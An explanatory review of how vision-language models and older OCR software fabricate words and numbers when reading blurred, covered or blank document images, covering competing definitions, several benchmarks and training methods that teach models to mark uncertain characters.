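# Fabricated Text Readings: How Vision-Language Models Invent Words and Numbers in Documents, Charts and Scenes

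## How software reads text in an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the text in an image into characters that a computer can search, copy and edit. Libraries use it on scanned newspapers, companies use it on invoices, and people use it on their phones to read street signs and menus. For decades, OCR software compared the shapes on a page with the shapes of known letters, and its mistakes tended to be easy to recognize, such as "rn" in place of "m" or a letter "l" in the middle of a price. Vision-language models (VLMs) now do much of this work. They are language models that accept images as well as text and write their output one small piece at a time. VLMs usually handle bad scans and crooked photographs better than the older software, but where the print is blurred, very small or missing, they sometimes write fluent words and plausible figures that the image does not support.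 These fabricated readings are hard to spot because they read so well.

### Pipeline OCR

Older systems are called pipelines because they pass a page through separate stages. The best-known open-source example is Tesseract, which Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994 and released to the public in 2005. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes how it worked.

Tesseract first traced the outline of every connected mark on the page, sorted the marks into lines of text, and cut the lines into words at the gaps. Then it tried to recognise the characters. For each candidate character, a classifier extracted 50 to 100 short pieces of outline, recorded the position and angle of each, and compared them with stored prototypes of letters and digits. The distance from the best-matching prototype served as a measure of confidence. When a word scored badly, the program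 split the worst-scoring mark in two, or joined the fragments of a broken letter, and tried again. Words that scored well on the first pass became training examples of the document's own typeface, and the program retried the rest on a second pass.

Dictionaries had a small part in this. Tesseract compared the raw string of best-matching letters with alternatives such as the best dictionary word and the best number, but Smith wrote that it contained "relatively little linguistic analysis". It could therefore read a smudged "e" as a "c", even when the resulting word was not in any dictionary.

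Since version 4, a neural network has read each line as a whole. Gilbey and Schönlieb (2021) describe the process in *An end-to-end Optical Character Recognition approach for ultra-low-resolution printed text images*. The program finds the areas of text, divides them into paragraphs and lines, scales each line to a height of 36 pixels and passes it to the network, which returns the most likely string of letters and spaces, with a confidence score for each word. On scans at 300 dots per inch (dpi), the resolution for which most OCR software is designed, the score was a fairly good estimate of the chance that the word was right, so an archive could have a person check the low-scoring words. At 60 dpi, the score was no longer a good estimate.

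Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If the first stage misses a line, the recogniser never receives it, and no later stage can restore it. But a recogniser that works on one strip of pixels has little material for making up a sentence. When it fails, it garbles the strip or leaves it out.

### Vision-language models

A VLM can read text without separate stages for finding lines and identifying letters. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026), describes a design in three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of visual tokens, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes text based on them. A token is the unit that a language model processes. It can represent a word, part of a word or a small region of an image, and inside the model it is a long list of numbers.

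Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical case. Its encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each patch, taking the other patches into account. A component called the merger in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) then compresses each block of two by two patches into a single visual token, so there is one token for every square of 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 visual tokens, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images.

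The language model receives these tokens together with an instruction, for instance to transcribe the page. It computes a probability for every text token in its vocabulary, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the output, and the model runs again for the next. The probability of a whole transcription y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is the product of these steps:

p(y₁ … yₙ | image) = p(y₁ | image) × p(y₂ | image, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | image, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

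A vision-language model predicts each word from the image and all the text it has written so far. At the end of a letter, "sincerely" is a likely next word after "Yours", almost regardless of what the image shows. A wrong word early in a line also becomes input for every later word. The output is usually plain text, without the confidence score that Tesseract can attach to each word.

General-purpose VLMs such as GPT-6 transcribe text on request, as one of many tasks. OCR-specialised VLMs such as DeepSeek-OCR and GLM-OCR have the same kinds of parts but are trained mainly on documents.

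### How much detail reaches the model

Ten-point type is an ordinary size for a letter or contract. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so at 200 dpi the type is 10 ÷ 72 × 200, or about 28 pixels high, and an A4 page is about 2,340 pixels high. If the software shrinks the page to a height of 1,000 pixels before the encoder receives it, the type shrinks to about 12 pixels. A lower-case "x" is roughly half that height, so it has to fit into about six rows of pixels.

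A 16-pixel patch is now taller than the type. At the original size, a visual token of 32 by 32 pixels would have covered two or three characters of one line. After shrinking, it covers five or six characters in each of two lines, and only a few grey pixels distinguish a "c" from an "e", or a 3 from an 8.

Software can still read text this small if it has been trained on type of that size. Gilbey and Schönlieb retrained Tesseract's network on coarse type, merged the results of several passes over each page, and got 99.9% of characters right at 75 dpi across about 1,000 pages. The shrunken A4 page has a slightly higher resolution, roughly 85 dpi. Standard Tesseract needs more pixels per letter. *Resolution Requirements*, a guide from iDigBio, an American project for digitising museum specimens, gives the preferred height of a lower-case "x" as 20 pixels or more. Whether a VLM can read the text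 depends on what its encoder has learned to preserve. A visual token is a long list of numbers with room for several characters, but training on photographs and captions does little to teach an encoder to preserve details such as the crossbar of an "e".

Systems vary widely in how much they shrink images, and they now shrink them less than they did. *OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 early models, most of which accepted images of only 224 by 224 pixels. When a full A4 page is shrunk to that height, its 10-point type is less than 3 pixels high, which no software could read. Current limits are much higher, but they can still force a page to be shrunk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an A4 page at 130 dpi, or 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. At one visual token for each 28-pixel square, the page would need 2,145 tokens. The standard limit is 1,568, so the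 system reduces the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, and 10-point type drops from 18 pixels to between 15 and 16. Claude models with a higher limit take the same page at full size. OpenAI allows up to 30,000 patches for each image, after any resizing that the chosen model requires. With patches 32 pixels wide, the 200-dpi page above would need fewer than 4,000.

Some designs average heavily even without shrinking the page. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then pools them into 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide. Other systems cut a large page into tiles and encode each tile at full resolution, but patches in different tiles then cannot exchange information during encoding, according to *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025). Developers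 do not use tiny patches everywhere because, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, smaller patches preserve finer detail but produce longer sequences that require more computation. A person who uploads a scan cannot see any of this processing, because the file on the screen stays sharp.

### The language prior

A model's transcription depends on both visual evidence and a language prior. The visual evidence is what the pixels show about which characters are present, and the language prior is what the model would predict the text to say without the image. Human readers have a language prior too, which is why they can read a friend's bad handwriting.

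OCR depends on knowledge of which characters and words are likely to appear together. In many typefaces a capital "I", a small "l" and the digit "1" have nearly the same shape, and software can tell them apart only by the neighbouring characters. In *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR* (2011), Smith used a simulation on the Google Books corpus of 100 billion words to estimate how much this knowledge helps. He assumed a classifier that gets 2% of characters wrong, which makes 8.40% of words wrong. Using the frequencies of three-word sequences to help choose each word reduced the share of wrong words to 2.71%. His assumptions deliberately favoured the language model, so these gains are upper bounds. Word frequencies help because most text is ordinary, so when the shapes are doubtful, the most common word that fits is the best guess on average.

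The language model helps less when the character classifier is more accurate. With a classifier that got 0.2% of characters wrong, the same three-word model reduced the share of wrong words only from 0.84% to 0.52%, because it replaced many correct but unusual words with common ones. Smith called this "hallucination" in 2011, long before anyone used the word for chatbots that misread documents. He also recalled a version of Tesseract that read 8½″ as "oven". The program had built the best dictionary word it could from the classifier's lower-ranked guesses, reading the 8 as "o" and the inch mark as "n".

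In Tesseract, engineers could adjust the dictionary's influence with a numerical setting. A VLM has no such setting. It combines the visual evidence with its language model's prior in the same calculation, and that prior, learned from vast amounts of text, covers whole sentences and document types. Liu and colleagues showed how heavily early VLMs relied on the prior by testing them on 3,000 images of dictionary words and another set with the same words' letters shuffled. The VLMs' accuracy was an average of 57 percentage points lower on the shuffled words, compared with 4.6 points lower for a dedicated text recogniser. One VLM read "Message" correctly but failed on "egaesMs", although the letters were the same and just as clear. Those models are long out of date, but today's VLMs still generate text in the same way.

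### Counting errors

Researchers usually score a transcription by its edit distance from the true text, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If the true text is "due 14 March" and the software returns "duc 4 March", the edit distance is 2, because correcting the output takes one substitution (c to e) and one insertion (the missing 1). The character error rate (CER) is the edit distance divided by the number of characters in the true text, including spaces. Here it is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way, but with whole words. Two of the three words are wrong, so the WER is 67%.

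Added text also counts as an error. If the software returns "due 14 March 1987" for the same page, the five extra characters give a CER of 42% and the extra word gives a WER of 33%. With enough additions, either rate can exceed 100%. Both rates give the same weight to an "e" misread as a "c" and a wrong digit in a date, whatever the consequences for the reader.

### How far VLMs have taken over

As of late 2026, systems built around VLMs lead the benchmarks for transcribing whole pages, and their lead is largest on poor images. Li and colleagues compare systems on the same 1,355 pages, reproduced under five conditions that include warping, poor lighting and skew. PP-StructureV3, a pipeline toolkit, scored 84.68 out of 100 on flat scans and 37.98 on skewed pages. Every VLM-based system in the comparison scored above 85 in all five conditions.

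Pipelines are still widely used for steady, high-volume work with clear requirements, where predictable output and speed matter more than flexibility. They are also very small. PP-OCRv6, a pipeline toolkit from June 2026, has at most 34.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while most new OCR-specialised VLMs have around a billion or more. Many of the strongest systems are hybrids, in which one step finds the regions of the page and a VLM then reads each region. Li and colleagues expect specialist, unified and hybrid systems to continue to coexist.

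Results on a real archive are more mixed than on the benchmarks. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 systems on 175 pages from the Uruguayan military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. The median CER was 11.86% for Tesseract and 1.72% for the VLM Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode. But docTR, another pipeline, had a median of 5.74%, slightly better than the OCR-specialised DeepSeek-OCR2 at 6.20%. docTR also had a slightly lower mean than Qwen in reasoning mode, 10.23% against 11.17%, because Qwen transcribed most pages almost perfectly but made enough errors on a few to raise its average.

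## What makes a reading fabricated rather than merely wrong

An error rate measures how far a transcription is from the true text, but it does not distinguish a misread letter from a word with no basis in the image. Researchers usually call such a word a hallucination, but they differ on which errors qualify, so the same error may count as a hallucination in one study and not in another.

### Three definitions

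In their definition for typewritten archive pages, Gardella and colleagues class an error as a hallucination if the text is linguistically plausible but "lacks direct visual evidence in the source image or actively contradicts it". An "e" mistaken for a "c" on a damaged page is still an ordinary recognition error, while a word that fits the context but appears nowhere on the page is a hallucination. Gibberish does not qualify, even if it is unrelated to the page, because the text has to be plausible.

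*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies documents that have lost some of their text. It defines perceptual hallucination as occurring when VLMs "generate information as if perceived, despite absent or damaged visual evidence". This definition depends on the state of the image and how the model presents its answer, so an output can count even if it is correct or implausible. For this reason, the paper's benchmark, DocHallu, pairs each intact document image with a damaged copy.

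In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied signs and labels in photographs. They use "semantic hallucination" for "semantically plausible yet visually incorrect answers". When they edited a sign so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL", models still answered "MOTEL", the more usual word, although nothing was blurred or covered.

Applied literally, the definitions give the following answers to the question of whether each case is a hallucination.

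| Case | Gardella and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name written where there is only a smudge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "e" read as "c" | No | Only if the letter is damaged | Only if the result is plausible |
| "prbolem" transcribed as "problem" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A blurred word guessed correctly | No | Yes | No |
| An unlabelled bar reported as 47.3 | Only if the value is wrong | Arguably, as no number is printed | Only if the value is wrong |
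| A paragraph silently left out | No | No | No |

They agree about the smudge, which is the case most people have in mind. They also agree about the missing paragraph, because none of them covers text that a model leaves out.

### Where the definitions part

Reading "e" as "c" is easy to classify when the result is "duc". It is harder to classify when a medical report says "The ear was badly damaged" and the software returns "The car was badly damaged". The new sentence is fluent and contradicts the page, so it meets Gardella and colleagues' literal definition, even though they exempt this same mistake in their example. The exemption applies if the error came from the shape of the letter rather than an expectation about the sentence, but a reader can't tell the cause from the transcription.

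*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside the models by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token with and without the image. If a word is nearly as probable without the image, the image contributed little to it. On Ancient Greek editions, the whole-word substitutions of olmOCR-2-7B, an OCR-specialised VLM, depended less on the image than its confusions of single letters did. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. A fluent wrong word is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the page.

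That comparison requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the researchers could get for only three of their five VLMs. Most studies have to classify errors from the text alone, with fairly crude rules. In their error table for Greek, Karamolegkou and colleagues count a word with one or two wrong letters as a character confusion and a word with more as a substitution. By that rule, reading "prbolem" as "problem", an edit distance of 2, would be a character confusion. When Liu and colleagues analysed the inner layers of their models, they treated the first token that differed from the true answer as the hallucinated one, so their analysis could also include ordinary misreadings.

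The "prbolem" example comes from *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* by Lee, Mohta and colleagues. The typo is legible, so a definition of fabrication that requires damaged evidence would exclude this case. Lee and colleagues count "problem" as a transcription error, even though the writer obviously meant that word, because they are testing whether the output matches the page. They accept that such corrections can be useful, but a proofreader who used the model to digitise a manuscript would not see the typos she was hired to find.

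Charts raise a different difficulty because an unlabeled bar still indicates its approximate value. Suppose the axis runs from 0 to 100 over 200 pixels and the software that drew the chart rounded each bar to a whole pixel. Each pixel then represents half a unit, so values of 47.3 and 47.4 would both give a bar 95 pixels high. "About 47" is a legitimate estimate from the bar's height. "47.3" has a decimal place that the drawing cannot support, and a reader will probably assume that the number was printed on the chart. Reporting 47.3 is a fault even if the original spreadsheet value happens to be 47.3.

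An omission adds no text, but it can still produce a false statement. For example, minutes might be typed over three lines: "The committee did not approve the / transfer of funds. It did approve the / appointment of a treasurer." If the model skips the middle line, the transcription reads "The committee did not approve the appointment of a treasurer," which is false even though every word is on the page. Gardella and colleagues and Karamolegkou and colleagues both classify omissions separately, which seems right because the remedy is to find the missing text rather than to distrust the text that is there.

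Some text looks invented only because the reference transcription is incomplete. The Greek reference texts leave out running heads, page numbers and similar material, so a system that reads them correctly is marked wrong for adding words. Extra words made up 31.7% of the errors counted against Kraken, a conventional OCR program trained on such editions, and Karamolegkou and colleagues describe most of them as faithful reading. Anyone who counts fabricated text has to check it against the image as well as the reference.

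### Is a correct guess a fault?

Suppose a letter ends with "Yours" and a blurred word, the model transcribes the word as "sincerely", and the original did say "sincerely". Gardella and colleagues define hallucinations as a class of errors, so this correct guess would not count as one. It would count under the wording of Hwang and colleagues, because the model gave the word as if it had seen it.

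A good defence of the model is that the word "Yours" and the rest of the letter are also in the image, so a reading that relies on them has some basis. Human readers and OCR software both depend on such context, and a rule against using it would make every system worse.

The difficulty is that context helps with some words much more than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates the two sources of information. For two candidate words A and B,

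p(A | image) / p(B | image) = [p(image | A) / p(image | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

Here "image" means the pixels at the doubtful spot. The first ratio on the right is the visual evidence, or how much better the pixels fit A than B. The second is the language prior, which includes everything the surrounding text suggests. If the blur is so heavy that both words would look the same, the first ratio is 1 and the answer depends entirely on the prior. If letters of this sort end in "sincerely" twenty times as often as in "faithfully", and nothing else is likely, guessing "sincerely" will be right about 95% of the time. If the blurred text is the day of the month in a date, and nothing else in the letter narrows it down, a guess will be right about 3% of the time. The model can write both guesses in the same confident way, and a reader who has only the transcription cannot tell which was the safe one.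 If only wrong guesses count as faults, the model is at fault for about thirty of every thirty-one guesses at the day but not for the other, although it did the same thing each time.

A correct guess can also be less useful than a reading. If an invoice lists two items, 40 and 60, and the total is blurred, a model that writes "100" is very probably right. But an auditor checks totals because some are wrong, and a total that the model calculated from the items will always pass the check. Historians of spelling have a similar problem if a model fills every blurred patch with the usual form of a word. Unusual forms will disappear from the worst-printed pages, and the usual form will look more common than it was. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that unsupported substitutions can enter digital editions and linguistic corpora as if they were faithful transcriptions.

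Researchers use different standards for what a model should write in these places. Gardella and colleagues want archive transcriptions to follow the source, and they think a transcription that silently completes or corrects the source may be worse than one with small recognition errors. This goes further than their own definition, because a silent completion can be correct.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, instead ask what a person could still recognise. They built KIE-HVQA, a test that uses damaged identity cards, receipts and similar documents, and trained a model with rewards based on three levels of legibility. The model should keep clear characters, keep partly obscured characters that a person could recognise but flag them as anomalous, and leave a space for characters that nobody could identify. For example, if the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and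 the "ti" is completely hidden, the model should supply the "e" and leave a gap for the "ti", even though any reader of English would know the word. This is stricter than asking whether a person could read the word, because each letter must be recognisable on its own. What counted as visible also depended partly on models, since He and colleagues checked their test images by showing several models the damaged characters cut out from their surroundings.

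*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the model guess but trains it to put uncertainty tags around the parts of its transcription that it considers unreliable. According to Paper Notes' summary, a word needs a tag if the model gets it wrong, whether or not the pixels are legible. A tag around correct text counts as a false alarm, even if the text is blurred. The advantage is that nobody has to judge legibility, because comparing the transcription with the true text settles every case. The scoring rewards a lucky guess at a blurred date as much as a safe guess at a blurred "sincerely". Over thousands of training examples, though, most untagged guesses at dates will be wrong, so training encourages the model to tag them.

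Both training schemes let a model use context or damaged letters as long as it signals its doubt. This seems the best answer to the question about correct guesses, because the fault lies in presenting a guess as a reading. Editors of ancient inscriptions have long worked this way. They put the missing letters they restore in square brackets so that readers can accept or reject them.

### Which standard suits which use

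An exact archival copy needs the strictest standard. Its readers want to know what is written on the page, including the misspellings, and many will never see the original. Lee and colleagues list legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts among the material that needs literal transcription. If a model fills a gap in such a copy with a plausible word, readers have no reason to check the scan, as they would if the gap had been left.

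For a searchable text, it makes sense to accept the kinds of guesses the model usually gets right. A search for "beautiful" will miss "Beau  ful", and a wrong guess does little harm if each result opens the page image. This applies more to ordinary words than to names and reference numbers, which are often what people search for. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) gives some evidence of the difference, from an experiment that ran the same document tasks on clean digital files and on artificially degraded page images. The system scored 0.825 on the clean files, 0.756 when a VLM read the degraded pages and zero when Tesseract did. The VLM had restored the standard prefixes of identifiers from context. On real scans, which were dirtier and longer, its transcriptions did more damage, partly because some identifiers followed no convention that could be used to restore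 them.

Forms, receipts and prescriptions fit the standard of human legibility because a clerk would usually read them if a model didn't. A clerk would accept a slightly smudged digit but query one that had disappeared. In an example from He and colleagues, the dosage unit on a prescription is clear but the frequency is not. The sensible output gives the unit and leaves the frequency open, even if "twice daily" is the most common instruction for that drug. A single document may need more than one standard. In a contract, guessing a blurred word in a stock clause may do no harm, but guessing the price could be expensive.

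### A working definition

From here on, a *fabricated reading* is output that a model presents as read from the image but that the image does not support. The image supports a reading when the marks at that place, even if damaged, make it more likely than the other words or numbers that would fit the context. A correct guess without that support is still fabricated unless the model marks it as a guess. Most experiments can count only the fabricated readings that are wrong, so their counts leave out unsupported guesses that happened to be correct.

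A *misreading* is a recognition error that comes from the shapes of the characters, such as "c" for "e", and it is still a misreading if the result is a real word. *Rewriting* is a form of fabricated reading in which the model replaces legible text with a more common word or spelling. An *estimate* from a chart is legitimate if the model presents it as an estimate, but it is a fabricated reading if the model presents it as a printed value or gives it more precision than the drawing allows. An *omission* leaves text out and is a separate fault. Some cases, such as "car" for "ear", will stay doubtful because the same wrong word can come from the shape of a letter or from the model's tendency to produce likely words.

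## Blurred, covered and missing text

Researchers can test for fabricated readings by damaging part of a document whose text they know and asking a model to read it. They then know what the page said and roughly how much of it is still visible, which they could only guess for a smudged old page. Most OCR benchmarks use clean scans of modern documents, so they rarely test how models read damaged text. Gardella and colleagues warn that reliance on the language prior may become a liability on severely degraded pages.

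### Damaging single characters

The KIE-HVQA test by He and colleagues has 400 items, each a document image with a question about one value on it, such as an ID number. (KIE stands for key information extraction, the task of finding such values.) The researchers drew on 100 questions from OCRBench, receipts from the WildReceipt dataset, and identity cards and similar documents with fictional details, which they made with GPT-4o's image generator and Photoshop. They used software to locate each character of the answer, then blurred or covered some of those characters.

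Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged whether each damaged character was still visible. A person decided only when the models disagreed, according to the conference version of the paper by He and colleagues. If both models wrongly judged a missing character to be visible, nobody would catch the mistake. This is a weakness because the test is meant to detect the same error, in which models report characters that aren't visible.

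Two nutrition labels show the faults that the test is meant to catch. On one, the second digit of the carbohydrate content is covered, and a small Qwen model answered "54.1g", inventing the 4. On the other, the middle digit of the sodium content is partly covered. GPT-4o answered "224mg", and its fault was failing to mention this. The model that He and colleagues trained also read the digit as a 2, but marked it as partly covered.

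The scoring follows from the three levels of legibility. A perfect answer to the "Beautiful" example reports the six clear letters, marks the "e" as partly covered and leaves a gap for the two lost ones. The test gives one score for the clear characters, one for the unclear characters and one for the final text, and then averages them. Each score is based on similarity to the right answer, which He and colleagues define in their training method as

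similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

Here are the results for some of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Clear | Unclear | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13.1 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
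| InternVL3-78B | 6.1 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Trained 7B model | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The trained model has only 7 billion parameters, but it beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points in what He et al. call "hallucination-free accuracy".

### Reading or following the format

The scores for clear characters, in the first column, are hard to believe. GPT-4o scored 22.8%, and several models did worse on clear characters than on damaged ones. GPT-4o got 163 out of 200 on OCRBench's ordinary questions of the same type, but it scored only 24.4% for clear characters on the part of KIE-HVQA that comes from those questions.

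Fabrication alone would not produce such a low score. Suppose a model answers "Beautiful" without any marks, and the scorer treats all nine letters as clear. The letters that are actually clear spell "Bauful", so the edit distance is 3 and the similarity is 1 − 3/9, or 67%. A model that read every visible letter correctly and made up the rest would still score fairly well in the first column. To score 23%, it would have to misread most of the clear text or answer in a form the scorer could not use.

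The second explanation seems more likely. The trained model had seen the answer format during training, while the others probably had only written instructions. InternVL3-78B scored less than half as high as the smaller InternVL3-38B, which is easier to explain by a difference in following instructions than in visual ability. Even the trained model scored only 55.5% on clear characters, although it got 183 out of 200 on OCRBench's ordinary questions.

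A rule in the similarity function may explain why models often scored higher on damaged characters than on clear ones. The function gives 100% when the correct answer and the model's answer are both empty. If the test uses the same rule, a model that never marks any characters as damaged gets full marks for damaged characters wherever there are none, but the rule doesn't raise its score for clear characters.

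Formatting is probably not the full explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 55.1% on the OCRBench questions, close to the trained model's 63.1%. On receipts, Gemini scored only 26.9%, while the trained model scored 58.1%. Receipts seem to dominate the overall result, since the published averages are consistent only if receipts have about 60% of the weight. Receipts also favour the trained model, because He and colleagues trained it on part of WildReceipt.

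The preprint also appears to contain copying errors. Its scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a model listed as "Qwen2.5-VL-8B" are identical in every column. The second row was probably meant to show Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for the trained model, so it is unclear how well that model did before training.

Even with perfect formatting, the scores would be a poor measure of how often a model fabricates. The answer "54.1g" differs from the right answer in one character out of five, so its final text would score 80%. A genuine misreading of the 1 as a 7 would lower the score by the same amount. The 28-point lead over GPT-4o therefore combines better marking of damage, better compliance with the format and familiarity with receipts, and the scores don't show how much each contributes. A simple control would be to give every model the undamaged images with the same instructions. If GPT-4o also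 scored 23% on those, the format would explain its low score.

### Rewarding a model for leaving gaps

The training is more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o because it includes comparisons between models that had all learned the format. He and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They generated images of words in random fonts with varying damage. GPT-4o described the images, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that cannot see images, used the descriptions to reason in writing about which characters were legible. They then trained the Qwen model on the images and these texts.

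The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a formula scores them. The reward is a weighted sum of the three similarities:

reward = c₁ × unclear + c₂ × clear + c₃ × final text

He et al. also give a version that multiplies the similarities by a factor based on character counts, apparently to reduce the reward when a model reports the wrong number of clear or damaged characters.

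For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If four answers to the "Beautiful" image earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the results are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the model's other abilities can change.

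Under this reward, a complete and correct "Beautiful" scores lower than an answer that leaves a gap for the "ti", whereas Guan and colleagues' scoring does not penalize a lucky guess.

Fine-tuning alone brought the average to 52.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 58.1%. On unclear characters, the model scored 57.3% after fine-tuning alone and 61.3% after reinforcement learning with the full reward, but 44.2% when He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters. If that experiment started from the same fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning with that reward undid part of what the model had learned about marking damage. This is perhaps the most useful result in the paper, because ordinary OCR training also rewards correct characters without any reward for marking gaps.

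The training did not noticeably harm ordinary reading. On OCRBench questions about scene text, documents and key information, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183 out of 200, and the original Qwen model scored 181, 181 and 182.

### Original and damaged pairs

DocHallu, the benchmark by Hwang and colleagues, has models read both the damaged copy and the undamaged original in each of its 2,671 pairs, a control that KIE-HVQA lacks. A model that reads a value correctly on the original can evidently find the right place, read the print and answer in a usable form. If it then gives a value for the damaged copy where the print is gone, poor reading ability and poor formatting are no longer good explanations.

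Hwang and colleagues found perceptual hallucination in every model they tested, with higher rates for numbers than for words. One likely reason is that six letters of "receipt" are enough to identify the seventh, while the other digits of an amount usually provide no information about a missing one. Wrong digits are also often harder to notice than wrong words, which is a problem for anyone processing invoices.

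Hwang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the models the problem arises. They copied some of a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, from one run into another and observed how the output changed.

Suppose a receipt shows a total of 48.60, and a blot covers the 8 in a damaged copy. A researcher first runs the model on the original and saves its activations. She then runs it on the damaged copy, where it writes 43.60. In a third run, again on the damaged copy, she replaces the activations at one place, such as a single layer of the vision encoder, with the saved ones. If the model now writes 48.60, the saved activations from that place carried the information that the damaged run lacked. Repeating this at many places shows where differences between the two runs affect the answer.

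A common way to score each place is to measure how much of the lost probability the patch restores:

restored share = (p_patched − p_damaged) ÷ (p_original − p_damaged)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct digit. If p is 0.98 with the original image, 0.10 with the damaged copy and 0.76 after the patch, the restored share is (0.76 − 0.10) ÷ (0.98 − 0.10), or 75%.

Hwang and colleagues strongly linked the hallucinations to errors that begin in the vision encoder and can grow as the model writes its text. This growth is plausible, since a model that has written a false subtotal is more likely to write a total that matches it.

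But this finding needs careful interpretation because, in the usual VLM design, the language model receives information about the image only through the visual tokens. Replacing all of them with those from the original image is therefore bound to bring back the original answer. The method is informative only when the patches are smaller, for instance when patching one layer restores the reading and patching another doesn't. The encoder's activations will also naturally differ when the 8 is missing from the image, because the encoder never received it.

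How the encoder represents the blot matters more. If its tokens look like those of a clear 3, the language model cannot detect the problem, and the encoder needs fixing. If they look like those of a blot, the language model has evidence that the digit is covered but writes one anyway, so developers would do better to train it to leave a gap. Patching from the original shows that the correct digit is missing but does not distinguish between these cases. A researcher could tell them apart by training a small classifier to detect covered characters from the visual tokens alone.

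Hwang and colleagues also tried using a language-model filter to catch fabricated readings after the vision-language model had written them. It reduced users' exposure to hallucinations by 36% on average and by up to 88%. This reduction has to be weighed against the correct readings that such a filter removes, since a filter that blocked every answer would reduce exposure by 100%. If the filter receives only the text, it can flag a total that doesn't match its items but cannot detect that a plausible date is fabricated.

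### Blank pages

The most extreme case is a page with no text. Scanned archives contain many blank pages, such as the backs of single-sided letters, and the correct transcription of these is empty. Li and colleagues define OCR as faithful transcription, in which a reader can verify every element of the output against the image, so any words transcribed from a blank page would fail this definition.

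An early version of olmOCR, an OCR-specialised VLM from the Allen Institute for AI, often made up text when given a blank page. *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) attributes this to a bug in the software that loaded the training data, which skipped every blank page, so the model was never trained on one. The researchers fixed the bug and retrained the model, and the Allen Institute for AI listed the fix in its release notes for 13 August 2025.

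A language model stops writing when it produces a special end token, and it learns when to do so from its training examples. If every example page has text, the model never learns that a transcription can end before the first word. Given a blank image, it then generates words from its language prior.

The model's benchmark score was 78.5 out of 100 both before and after the correction, with a margin of error of 1.1. Scores for particular kinds of document rose or fell slightly, with old scans of mathematics rising from 77.5 to 79.9 and other old scans falling from 45.4 to 43.9.

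The benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, could hardly have detected the improvement. It consists of about 7,000 yes-or-no tests on 1,400 documents, such as whether a phrase appears in the output or whether one table cell is to the right of another. *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) lists seven categories of document, none of which is blank pages. Some tests check for faulty output, but only for long repetitions and stray characters from other scripts, so a fluent invented paragraph in English would pass.

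A more basic problem with character error rate is that it is undefined for blank pages, because the true text has a length of zero. Anyone averaging page scores has to leave these pages out or make up a rule for them. A yes-or-no test only has to check that the output is empty, which requires no transcription. Surprisingly, a benchmark built from such tests had no test for blank pages, even though Poznanski and colleagues describe adding tests when users find new failures.

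### Missing images

General-purpose models have a similar problem when the image is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked frontier models questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine and science, without supplying any images. In one setup, most models gave highly confident answers 90% to 100% of the time, as if they were looking at a picture.

The study calls this a mirage and reserves "hallucination" for false details added to an input that exists. The distinction matters less for document reading, where both faults produce words that no image supports. For example, a company might automatically send invoices to a model and ask for the supplier, date and total. If an upload fails and no file is attached, a model that behaves like those in *MIRAGE* will fill in all three fields without raising an error.

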